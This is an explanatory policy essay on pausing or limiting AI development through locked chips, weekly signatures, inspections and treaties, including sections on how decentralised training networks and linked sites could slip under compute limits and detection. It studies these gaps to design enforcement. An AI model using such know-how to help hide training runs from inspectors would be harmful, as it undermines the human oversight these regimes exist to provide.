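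AI has made the timetable look less safe. In July 2026 an Anthropic model found an attack that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the steps an attacker needs from 2^128 to 2^64, or about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK was not in use, and its designers withdrew it. According to Basis Desk's *Crypto capitulation deepens as AI security alarms trigger cryptographic overhaul* (2026), the model took 60 hours, and the result prompted warnings that an attack on the curve behind Ethereum's accounts, using only ordinary computers, could appear as soon as 2027.

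No laboratory has confirmed such an attack. According to Basis Desk, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, judged on 2 December 2026 that recent advances were not an immediate or widespread hazard, but they urged companies to upgrade soon. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that the Ethereum Foundation had by then made defence against quantum and AI attacks its highest priority and doubled its protocol security team.

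HAWK also gives reason for caution about the replacements, since experts had designed it to withstand quantum computers. The Foundation is moving to signatures built from hash functions, which rest on fewer untested assumptions. Danga (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* that the researchers have chosen a single hash function for these signatures, building on one that Ethereum already uses. Relying on one function makes the system easier to check, but a flaw in that function would affect the whole system at once.

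The three bodies in Buterin's scheme could use hash-based signatures from the start. These take up several kilobytes each, compared with 64 bytes for a typical elliptic-curve signature. The extra size is a serious burden for a network that handles a million validators' votes, but trivial for a message that a chip receives once a week.

The chips' own keys are harder to replace. A chip sold in 2027 might still be running in 2033, well after Ethereum's developers plan to have abandoned elliptic curves. If the manufacturer had fused an elliptic-curve key into the silicon, and someone found a way to recover private keys from public ones, anybody could impersonate that chip, answer its location checks and sign its reports. Hashes would still protect old entries in the register, but nobody could trust new ones. Ethereum's users can agree to adopt new cryptography, but the owner of 10,000 such chips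 would have to replace them or let inspectors come and count them.

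## Do blockchain networks also make AI harder to control?

Several companies use blockchains to pay people around the world to train models together on computers that no single company owns. An AI control regime that monitors large data centres might miss such a network, and inspectors could not stop it by cutting the power to one building.

### How scattered computers train one model

Chips that train a model together normally share their results after every step. This takes a fraction of a second inside a data centre, but far too long over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years to train this way over connections that upload 60 megabits a second.

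The solution is to share much less, much less often. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model with 72 billion parameters that a company called Covenant AI trained in rounds:

1. Every contributor starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for about 20 minutes on its own share of the data.
2. The contributor works out how its copy has changed, keeps only the largest 1 in 64 of the changes, rounds them and uploads them. The rest carry over to later rounds.
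3. A scorer tests a sample of the uploads to see whether each one improves the model's predictions. If an upload helps more with random data than with the data its contributor was supposed to use, the contributor probably copied someone else's work and gets a negative score.
4. The scorer picks up to 20 of the best uploads. Everyone downloads them, averages them and begins the next round.

The exchange took about 70 seconds a round, so the chips spent roughly 94 per cent of their time training. Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards people for supplying computing power to AI projects, coordinated the contributors and gave them tokens. The uploads went through separate storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company.

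This kind of training does not depend on a blockchain. Pluralis Research, another company, admitted contributors through its own server. Blockchains make it easier to pay strangers, but banning blockchains would leave the training methods intact.

### The largest runs

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s belonging to approved contributors. For INTELLECT-2, it improved an existing model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores. This suits scattered computers because each can make its attempts separately, and more than 800 took part. According to Epoch AI, the computers making the attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the model. A rule that restricts training but lets finished models run would therefore have to specify whether making these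 attempts counts as training or as running a model. Prime Intellect used a central cluster for the larger INTELLECT-3.

Nous Research's Psyche network, also limited to approved participants, trained a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience. It scored 24 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. Covenant-72B, which anyone with the hardware could help to train, scored 67 per cent, slightly above a model of similar size that Meta released in 2023.

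Pluralis came closest to using home computers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that 330 outside machines, most with consumer graphics cards, helped train a model over 40 days in May and June 2026. Each machine held only one of the model's seven parts, so a small card was enough. But the median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, many times what a home computer has, so a lot of the machines were probably workstations or rented servers.

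| Model | Parameters | Who took part | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 approved groups of eight H100s | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | At least 70 contributors, up to 20 in each round | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 outside machines, about 60 at a time, and the company's own | 3.1 × 10^22 |
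| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 48 A100s in five American data centres | 7 × 10^20 |
| Teutonic-I | 8.6 billion | Anyone who could submit a better version | Unknown |

(The figures for Consilience, Covenant-72B and Orion-100B are estimates, at six operations per parameter for each token of training data.)

Parameter counts make some of these runs look more impressive than they were. Cruz's *Orion-100B* presents a 100-billion-parameter run as the largest of its kind, but that run was a test of whether the system worked. It lasted two days and used about 1/700 of the computation used for Covenant-72B. Victor's *Bittensor This Week* mentions a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on just four machines.

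Teutonic-I came from a contest rather than a joint run. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, contestants downloaded the current best version, improved it however they liked and submitted the result. A new version won only if it made clearly better predictions, and 203 submissions won in 70 days. The model's average score across 11 tests was higher than Covenant-72B's, although it has about an eighth as many parameters. The contest checked only the results, and nobody had to report what chips they had used. Regulators therefore cannot tell from the public record whether the contestants together passed a limit on computation.

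### How far behind the leading companies?

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. According to Clark in *ImportAI 449*, the decentralised run that produced Covenant-72B used perhaps 160 chips at a time, while leading companies use tens or hundreds of thousands.

Decentralised runs had been growing faster, about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading companies. If both trends continued, the networks would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, and the evidence so far in 2026 supports its doubts. At 20-fold growth a year, the largest decentralised run should have reached about 10^25 operations by now, but every known total in the table is less than a tenth of that. If the leading companies kept to their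 trend, the gap has widened to about 5,000-fold.

Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to be the main obstacle, because developers have several ways to reduce traffic that they have not yet combined. Using eight groups of chips instead of one lowers quality about as much as cutting the computation by a third. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a data centre to get the same result.

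The harder problem is getting enough chips. A contributor to Covenant-72B needed eight B200s, which Cruz says cost about $50 an hour to rent. At that price, a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly what a leading model uses, would cost close to $1 billion. Token buyers would have to provide that money, and if anyone can copy the finished model for free, it is hard to see how they would get it back. Pluralis hopes to solve this by keeping a model's parts divided among contributors, who could then charge for its use. Companies that can afford $1 billion have little reason to join, since their own data centres are more efficient.

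Two older networks suggest how large decentralised AI training networks could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second. A network that size could do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train a leading model of a few years ago. Bitcoin's miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, which is enough money to build a data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations. From these examples, Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, enough for another three to six years of rapid growth.

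The two examples pose very different problems for a regulator. Folding@home ran largely on ordinary people's computers. Bitcoin's machines draw about 14 gigawatts if they are as efficient as Epoch AI assumes, and an AI network of that size would have to fill large buildings with industrial chips. Regulators could find those buildings through satellites and power companies, like any other data centre.

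### Would home computers defeat a limit?

A B200 has the computing power of a little over two H100s, so each contributor to Covenant-72B would have exceeded the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows in an unmonitored cluster. Each of Pluralis's contributors would have been far below that limit. Together, the contributors' and company's machines, about 100 in all, averaged 9 × 10^15 operations a second, roughly equivalent to 22 H100s. That would exceed the limit if a cluster were defined as all the chips working on one model, but not if the chips in each building were counted separately. Under the first definition, inspectors would still have to discover that the machines were working together.

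The draft's limits on training would also apply to joint runs. All four finished joint runs with known totals used between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a range in which a developer would need approval and monitoring. None was large enough to be banned outright, but Covenant-72B used about half the operations that would trigger the ban.

Buterin's soft pause would exempt home computers. He wants to avoid "spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops" and does not want to force harsh measures on small countries. He sees the nuisance of fetching a signature every week as an advantage, because it would make people resist any attempt to extend the lock to their own machines. The exemption also limits how much power the scheme gives anyone.

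Decentralised training would probably do little harm during a short pause. The lock would stop new industrial chips in decentralised networks too, so a run like Covenant-72B would have to use older chips or stop. A volunteer network of home computers as large as Folding@home at its peak, running for two years without a break, could do about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, or 30 per cent of the computation in a leading run. If it needed six times as much computation as a data centre for the same result, its work would be equivalent to only about 5 per cent of a leading run. Better algorithms could make up part of the difference, though research would also slow down with most chips switched off.

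Decentralised training networks threaten a lasting treaty like Scher and colleagues' much more than a pause of one or two years. If the draft treaty's cap fell by a factor of three every year to keep pace with better algorithms, it would drop below the size of Pluralis's 2026 run after a little more than three years. After five years, Pluralis's network could exceed the cap in about five days. Governments would then have to monitor home computers or accept that they could not enforce the cap at that level. This is why Epoch AI says decentralised training restricts which models a rule can reach if enforcement relies on large data centres.

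### Is there an off switch?

Ansari describes a "no off-switch problem": regulators have no single point from which to shut down a peer-to-peer network. He attributes the strongest version of the argument to Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance. Mueller thinks that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control over the world's computers, which he considers unrealistic at best. Restricting the fast links between chips may not help either, since newer training methods need about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Ansari warns that if these methods keep scaling, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

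The actual networks are easier to find and stop than this suggests. They have to advertise to recruit strangers. Pluralis published its progress and the locations of participating machines on a public dashboard. Lidin and colleagues counted Covenant-72B's contributors from entries on Bittensor, though an entry shows an account rather than a person's name.

Most of these training networks also rely on a company that a court could give orders to. Pluralis decided who could join, and contributors' machines needed fresh credentials from it to stay connected. It ran the first and last parts of the model entirely on its own machines and used some of its own machines for every other part, so it held the whole model, though no outside contributor did. Covenant-72B depended on Cloudflare's storage. Governments could require such companies to register large runs, report the total computation and stop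 at a limit. They could also target payments to contributors. Sanctions drove most users away from Tornado Cash, and a training network that needs a steady supply of paid contributors might suffer even more.

Bittensor's members disagree about who controls the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant AI left in April 2026, accusing Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of holding the real power. The network's token fell 15 per cent. Covenant AI alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to its project. He replied that he had no power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). If Covenant AI is right, Steeves alone could do much of what a regulator would want done.

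But training on that part of Bittensor soon resumed without Covenant AI. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* reports that a replacement contest, which later produced Teutonic-I, started on 13 April, four days after the company announced its departure. The founder promised a model with 1 trillion parameters, but by August the contest had produced one with 8.6 billion. If a government closed one developer, another might similarly take its place within days, though perhaps with a much smaller model.

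Large companies can use the same methods to spread a training run across several of their own sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this as a separate development from community networks, and it may matter more to a regime because these companies already own most of the chips. Their motive is to get enough electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* points out that five gigawatts is hard to find in one place in the United States, but easier to find across several counties or states. Each site would still be large enough to detect, but a treaty would have to treat linked sites as one project. Otherwise, a company could stay under a limit set for each site.

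### A community with opposing aims

Many of the people best qualified to build a neutral control system are trying to make compute harder to control. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) acknowledges the case for regulating compute, then says that decentralised training "attacks this bottleneck directly". It aims to let networks of smaller groups train capable models. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, Brukhman (2026) calls decentralised networks a third competitor alongside the United States and China and suggests that the winner may not be a state.

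Buterin wants to spread power too, but he also wants the world to be able to stop most industrial chips. These aims conflict because developers of open networks take pride in letting anyone join and train whatever they like, while a control regime must be able to refuse some users and some training. Yet both need some of the same tools. Gensyn's method for settling disputes about a computation, for example, could serve either an open market in training or a treaty's inspectors.

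A network could in principle refuse runs above an agreed size, using checks similar to those Pluralis has already used to turn away machines that were too slow, ran altered software or had the wrong kind of chip. But token holders would have to accept less business, and contributors who objected could copy the software and start a network without the limit.

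## Would states accept it, and who would enforce it?

Buterin's scheme needs somebody to make factories put locks in chips, to search warehouses and to stop shipments at borders. A network can refuse a job, but it cannot do any of these things, and at present only governments can.

### What governments would have to do

Getting the lock into new chips is the simplest part, because few companies would have to comply. The United States could probably achieve most of this alone, because Nvidia is American and American export rules already bind many foreign factories that use American technology. The scheme would therefore probably begin with an order from the US government, even though it is supposed to belong to no state.

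That order would not bind Huawei, which designs AI chips that Chinese factories make. Beijing would have to give its own manufacturers the same order and let foreigners check that they obeyed. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without restricting anyone else, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

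Countries that make no advanced chips have less say, since suppliers could refuse to sell to any that would not admit inspectors. This gives suppliers a lot of leverage over future purchases but none over chips a country already has.

### One violation, from discovery to punishment

Suppose Birch reports that it has scrapped 2,000 chips, but moves them to a warehouse and starts a forbidden training run on them. An inspector notices that the shredding company never received them. A shared ledger helps because Birch signed the scrapping entry and cannot alter it or deny making it.

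The inspectors then ask to see the warehouse. A smart contract could record the request and mark Birch as in breach if no signed report arrives within three days. But if Birch's guards keep the gate shut, only the local police can open it.

Once inside, the inspectors find the chips running and sign a report. The ledger can show that nobody changed the report afterwards, count the council's votes on it and take Birch's bond, but somebody still has to cut the power, seize the chips and look for copies of the model.

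At their usual speed for AI work, 2,000 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about two weeks. If the council took a month to hear Birch's side, the run could finish at twice the limit before anyone ruled on it. Inspectors would therefore need the authority to cut the power before the council hears the case.

The weekly signatures would not help either, since the signers could stop Birch only by stopping everybody.

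Enforcement is much harder if Birch has its government's protection. Scher and colleagues list sanctions and visa bans, and in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also discussed destroying a violator's infrastructure. A public record might help a little by persuading other countries to join in. In 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons, using intelligence that other members could not check and that turned out to be wrong. Signed records from chips and inspectors would be easier to examine, although an unaltered record can still be false.

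### Can states enforce a rule that none of them can bend?

A regime that relies on police, customs officers and possibly air forces is not beyond the control of states. Its supporters can argue more convincingly that states could enforce a rule that no single state can bend. Just as a bank's guards protect a safe they cannot open, governments could make sure that every chip has the lock without any of them being able to issue a secret permission.

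This would change how a government has to cheat. Under an ordinary treaty, it might pressure the agency in charge or quietly get an exemption for its army. If the lock worked, the government would have to make chips without locks, break the locks on thousands of chips, or gain control of all three signers. Each of these involves more people and leaves more traces than privately pressuring an agency.

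But any government strong enough to enforce the rule could also stop enforcing it, and the lock gives other governments no new way to make it comply again. The United States and China could also agree to bend the rule. If they restarted the chips during a pause, publication would at least let Brazil or Nigeria see it, though neither country could do much about it.

The argument therefore works best where two or more powers distrust one another and each wants the limit to hold. If any of them would rather race to develop AI, the lock cannot change that preference.

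### What Washington has said

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The government's AI Action Plan, published two months earlier, had told agencies to counter Chinese influence in such bodies, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. A chip that stops working unless three international bodies sign a message each week closely fits what Kratsios rejected.

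The American position has since shifted a little. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China planned a dialogue on AI risks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommended a modest dialogue in which the two countries would exchange technical advice on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems, but would not discuss export controls or access to American models.

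When the United States and China met in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The talks achieved little. China would presumably make the same demand if asked to accept a lock on its chips, and it is hard to see why it would agree while the United States was restricting its supply.

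### What Beijing has said

China is less hostile to regulation and to international bodies. Another analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's AI rules, which include compulsory registration and testing of models, as the most extensive in the world. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. But Beijing has already objected to cryptocurrency and to remote controls in chips, both of which Buterin's design would use.

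In 2021 China's central bank and nine other agencies declared business in cryptocurrency illegal, so Chinese companies could not openly earn money as Ethereum validators or deposit a bond in ether. Their data centres could still fetch the weekly signatures, because reading the chain requires no ether. Even so, a chain that Chinese companies are not allowed to help run will look less neutral to Chinese officials than to Americans. China promotes permissioned ledgers, and it might more readily accept one of those or a log with some Chinese witnesses.

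The dispute over remote controls concerned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. But the regulator's general worry is reasonable, since whoever signs a chip's firmware can change what the chip does. If an American company installed the lock on the American government's orders, China would want to examine the design, test samples and have a say in who signed the firmware.

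### What Nvidia has said

Nvidia answered the Chinese accusation in an August 2025 blog post. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches and should not have any. He argued that a built-in switch is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments would exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s device that would have let American officials decrypt phone calls. Researchers soon found flaws in it.

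Reber's argument is strongest against a secret switch controlled by one government. Buterin's lock would be public and shared, and a thief who stole one of the three keys could not authorise anything. But Reber's point about single points of failure still applies, because under a 3-of-3 rule, anyone who disabled one signer's equipment for long enough would stop every chip. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the question, since customers abroad may prefer a Chinese chip that nobody can stop.

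Nvidia has made some concessions on tracking, a much milder measure. In March 2026 its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called a bill's proposed tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By December Nvidia was planning to make tracking compulsory for some foreign customers, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026).

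### The bills before Congress

Nvidia changed course under pressure from Congress. On 3 December 2026 senators from both parties questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips smuggled into China and about Nvidia's sales to a Singapore company called Megaspeed (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, has the full exchange). Five days later a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which runs to more than 4,000 pages. According to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, it would do three main things about chips:

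- give Congress power over exports of advanced chips
- make businesses track their chips
- press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the measure would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The House had not yet voted on it.

The best-known tracking proposal is the Chip Security Act. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require that every advanced chip sent abroad have some way of showing whether anyone had diverted it. The chip could answer location signals, or inspectors could check it periodically. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections at regular intervals give an owner time to move the chips, which is why nuclear inspectors arrive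 at short notice.

These measures would build some of what a global regime needs, including chips that can report their location and officials who know how to check it, but they also make a shared regime harder to negotiate. Washington alone would control the tracking, which is meant to keep chips out of China, so it is likely to confirm Beijing's suspicions about American hardware. Tighter export limits also give China more reason to make its own chips, and American law can't require locks in those.

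### The openings of autumn 2026

Outside Congress, some people asked for something closer to a common limit. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended using the dialogue with China to get verification methods ready.

In September Dario Amodei followed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to keep up. He set out three steps:

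1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading company.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law would otherwise stop them.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

Other heads of AI companies soon added their voices, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

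Amodei's essay is the most important of these openings because of who wrote it, but it gives Buterin only limited support. Amodei wants to slow down without halting training or giving up the American lead, whereas Buterin wants a limit that treats both sides alike. The two could agree on tools for checking compliance, a problem Amodei regards as a serious obstacle to any deal with China.

The public declarations were weaker. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings of serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text contains no deadlines or common limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, asked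 countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera. Such a framework could supply the international bodies that Buterin's scheme assumes, but it would need the consent of the United States and China.

### Plans that rely on treaties and inspectors

If the major powers did want a limit, several existing plans don't need a neutral network. The most detailed recent one is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

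Under Plan A, each country would move its AI chips into licensed data centres that the other's auditors could inspect. Auditors in the chip factories would make sure new chips went there too. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either government halt them at any time, and cruder switches would be used until that software was ready. Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, calls the deal "trustless" because neither side could cheat even if it wanted to.

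| Plan | Who can order a stop | How it takes effect | What restrains a state that cheats or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's soft pause | Any one of three international bodies | It withholds its weekly signature | Inspections, with no stated penalty |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | A council that begins with the United States and China | Inspectors and national authorities enforce it | Sanctions, then disruption of its projects |
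| Compute Pause Button | Regulators who license chips | They withhold licences | Chip tracking and export controls |
| Plan A | The United States or China, each alone | A command to the chips | The other side can disable its computing |

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a fifth plan, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in 2025. Under it, a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models trained above a threshold of compute and could pause their development if they judged the risk unacceptable.

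None of the four treaty plans is built on a blockchain. Plan A comes closest to Buterin's idea, because a switch that either government can use works like a rule requiring two signatures out of two. It would also carry the same risk of accidental halts. If the two governments had to renew the permission every week and each failed 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one such halt in a year would be 65 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for Buterin's three bodies.

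Buterin looks for signers that neither rival controls, while Plan A gives each rival a key. Plan A's arrangement is probably easier to negotiate, because neither government has to trust an outside signer, but it leaves out everyone else. Plan A already calls for data centres to report the size of their training runs to a public database. Posting a daily hash of that database on a public chain would let other countries check that the two powers had not rewritten it.

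China might resist giving third countries anything more than that. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* doubts that democracies other than the United States would have much influence in Plan A's governing consortium, because China would object to being outvoted. China would raise the same objection over the choice of Buterin's three bodies. If it thought two of them leaned towards the United States, the third would have to be one it trusted.

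### What happens when someone leaves

In Scher and colleagues' draft, leaving would not free a state from the limits, because the coalition would try to stop dangerous projects in non-members too. Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", meaning each side can wreck the other's data centres if the deal collapses, and this affects where the data centres are built. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a critic who could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if China had chosen Canada because the United States could easily attack it. Mowshowitz did not think this was an especially hard part of the problem if the economics worked.

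The threat has to be large enough to outweigh what a state might gain from hidden chips. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* expects the United States to be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips are under control. If China had the equivalent of 2 million H100s, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be 30,000. Those chips would pass Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 operations in about a day, but would need about 16 months to reach 5 × 10^26, roughly what it takes to train a leading model. That margin is small enough for a plan that slows the largest projects, but too large for one that forbids small ones.

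Plan A also rejects a complete shutdown of AI development, on the grounds that such an agreement would probably be unstable and hard to win support for. Buterin's pause would be less of a strain because it would last only a year or two, but his lock has no equivalent of Plan A's threat. A state that left after six months would lose the use of its locked chips but could still use all its others.

Another advantage of inspectors in an emergency is that they need no new hardware, so governments could probably send them within months of an agreement. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside laboratory staff, with access to the machines and the right to ask questions, could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide.

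### Would chip controls lead to surveillance?

Critics of Plan A objected that tracking every AI chip would create a global surveillance state. Alexander replied by comparing chips to Xanax, an addictive medicine that the United States controls closely. The factories that make it and the pharmacies that sell it register and submit to inspections, and every sale goes into a database. This annoys doctors and patients, but it has not turned the country into a dictatorship. There are far fewer chip factories than drug factories, and larger companies own them.

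He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden. He also points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration quietly required chipmakers to check the identities of their customers, and of their customers' customers, as part of a plan to sell some chips to China. None of the people who called Plan A dystopian seemed to have noticed this requirement.

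Home computers are the weak point in this defence. Alexander says nobody would need a licence for a laptop, since training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. But if production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double, Plan A would tax the devices or redesign their chips so that they could not train AI. At current growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s.

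Critics replied that they fear exactly this. Graphics and AI both largely involve multiplying tables of numbers, so a chip that does one can do the other to some extent. They expected manufacturers to design chips that fell just below any legal threshold, and regulators to respond by widening the rules until they covered ordinary machines. Alexander's defenders answered that AI chips differ from gaming chips in measurable ways, and that laws often draw arbitrary lines.

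The defenders are right about the present, and a rule that covers some chips and exempts others could work for a pause of a year or two. Their case is weaker for a lasting regime, which would have to cover home computers as algorithms improved.

Buterin's lock would intrude less than tracking does, because the chip receives the weekly message and reports nothing about its owner, location or work. A government also couldn't use the lock to switch off the chips of a newspaper or an opposition party without switching off everyone else's. Inspections to find chips without locks would add some intrusion, though inspectors wouldn't need to see the owner's data to check for a lock.

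Other parts of these plans restrict freedom more than the chip rules do. Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. In return, companies would have to publish the research behind their models, so that others with enough chips could build something similar. Alexander calls the ban a real drawback, and worries that a less idealistic government would adopt it without requiring companies to publish. Scher and colleagues would restrict some research on algorithms, and enforce this partly by interviewing researchers. They acknowledge that their agreement creates some openings for authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more.

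### Who hears an appeal?

Under ordinary regulation, a company that loses a licence can ask for reasons, appeal to a court and sometimes win damages. A smart contract carries out its rule at once, whether or not the inspectors' report was right. If it took Birch's $160 billion bond because of a faulty sensor, Birch would have nobody to ask for the money back.

Buterin's lock avoids part of this objection because it requires no judgement about any particular person. A pause affects everyone. But it could still ruin a company that had done nothing wrong, and that company might have no remedy, because international organisations are usually immune from national courts. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010 and thousands of people died, American courts refused to hear the victims' case. A hospital that lost its computing because one of the three bodies missed a deadline could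 likewise expect no compensation, unless the treaty set up a fund to provide it.

For bonds and registers, the code could allow appeals. The contract might hold a forfeited bond for 60 days and return it if two out of three named courts signed an order. This would give up some of the certainty that made the contract attractive, and the courts would have the final say. But if the courts were in rival countries, no single government could reverse a penalty, which is most of what the designers wanted.

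A shared court is also easy to paralyse. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes until December 2019, when it no longer had enough judges because the United States had blocked new appointments, which require every member's consent. Since then, a state that loses a case has been able to stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing "into the void", where no one can hear the appeal. An AI regime that needed unanimous consent to appoint its judges could fail in the same way.

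A body starts a pause by withholding its weekly signature, so a court may also have no order or stated reason to review. A treaty could require a body that refused to sign to publish its reasons within a day, and let a panel of judges overrule the refusal. But the chips respond only to signatures, so the panel would need its own key to enforce its ruling.
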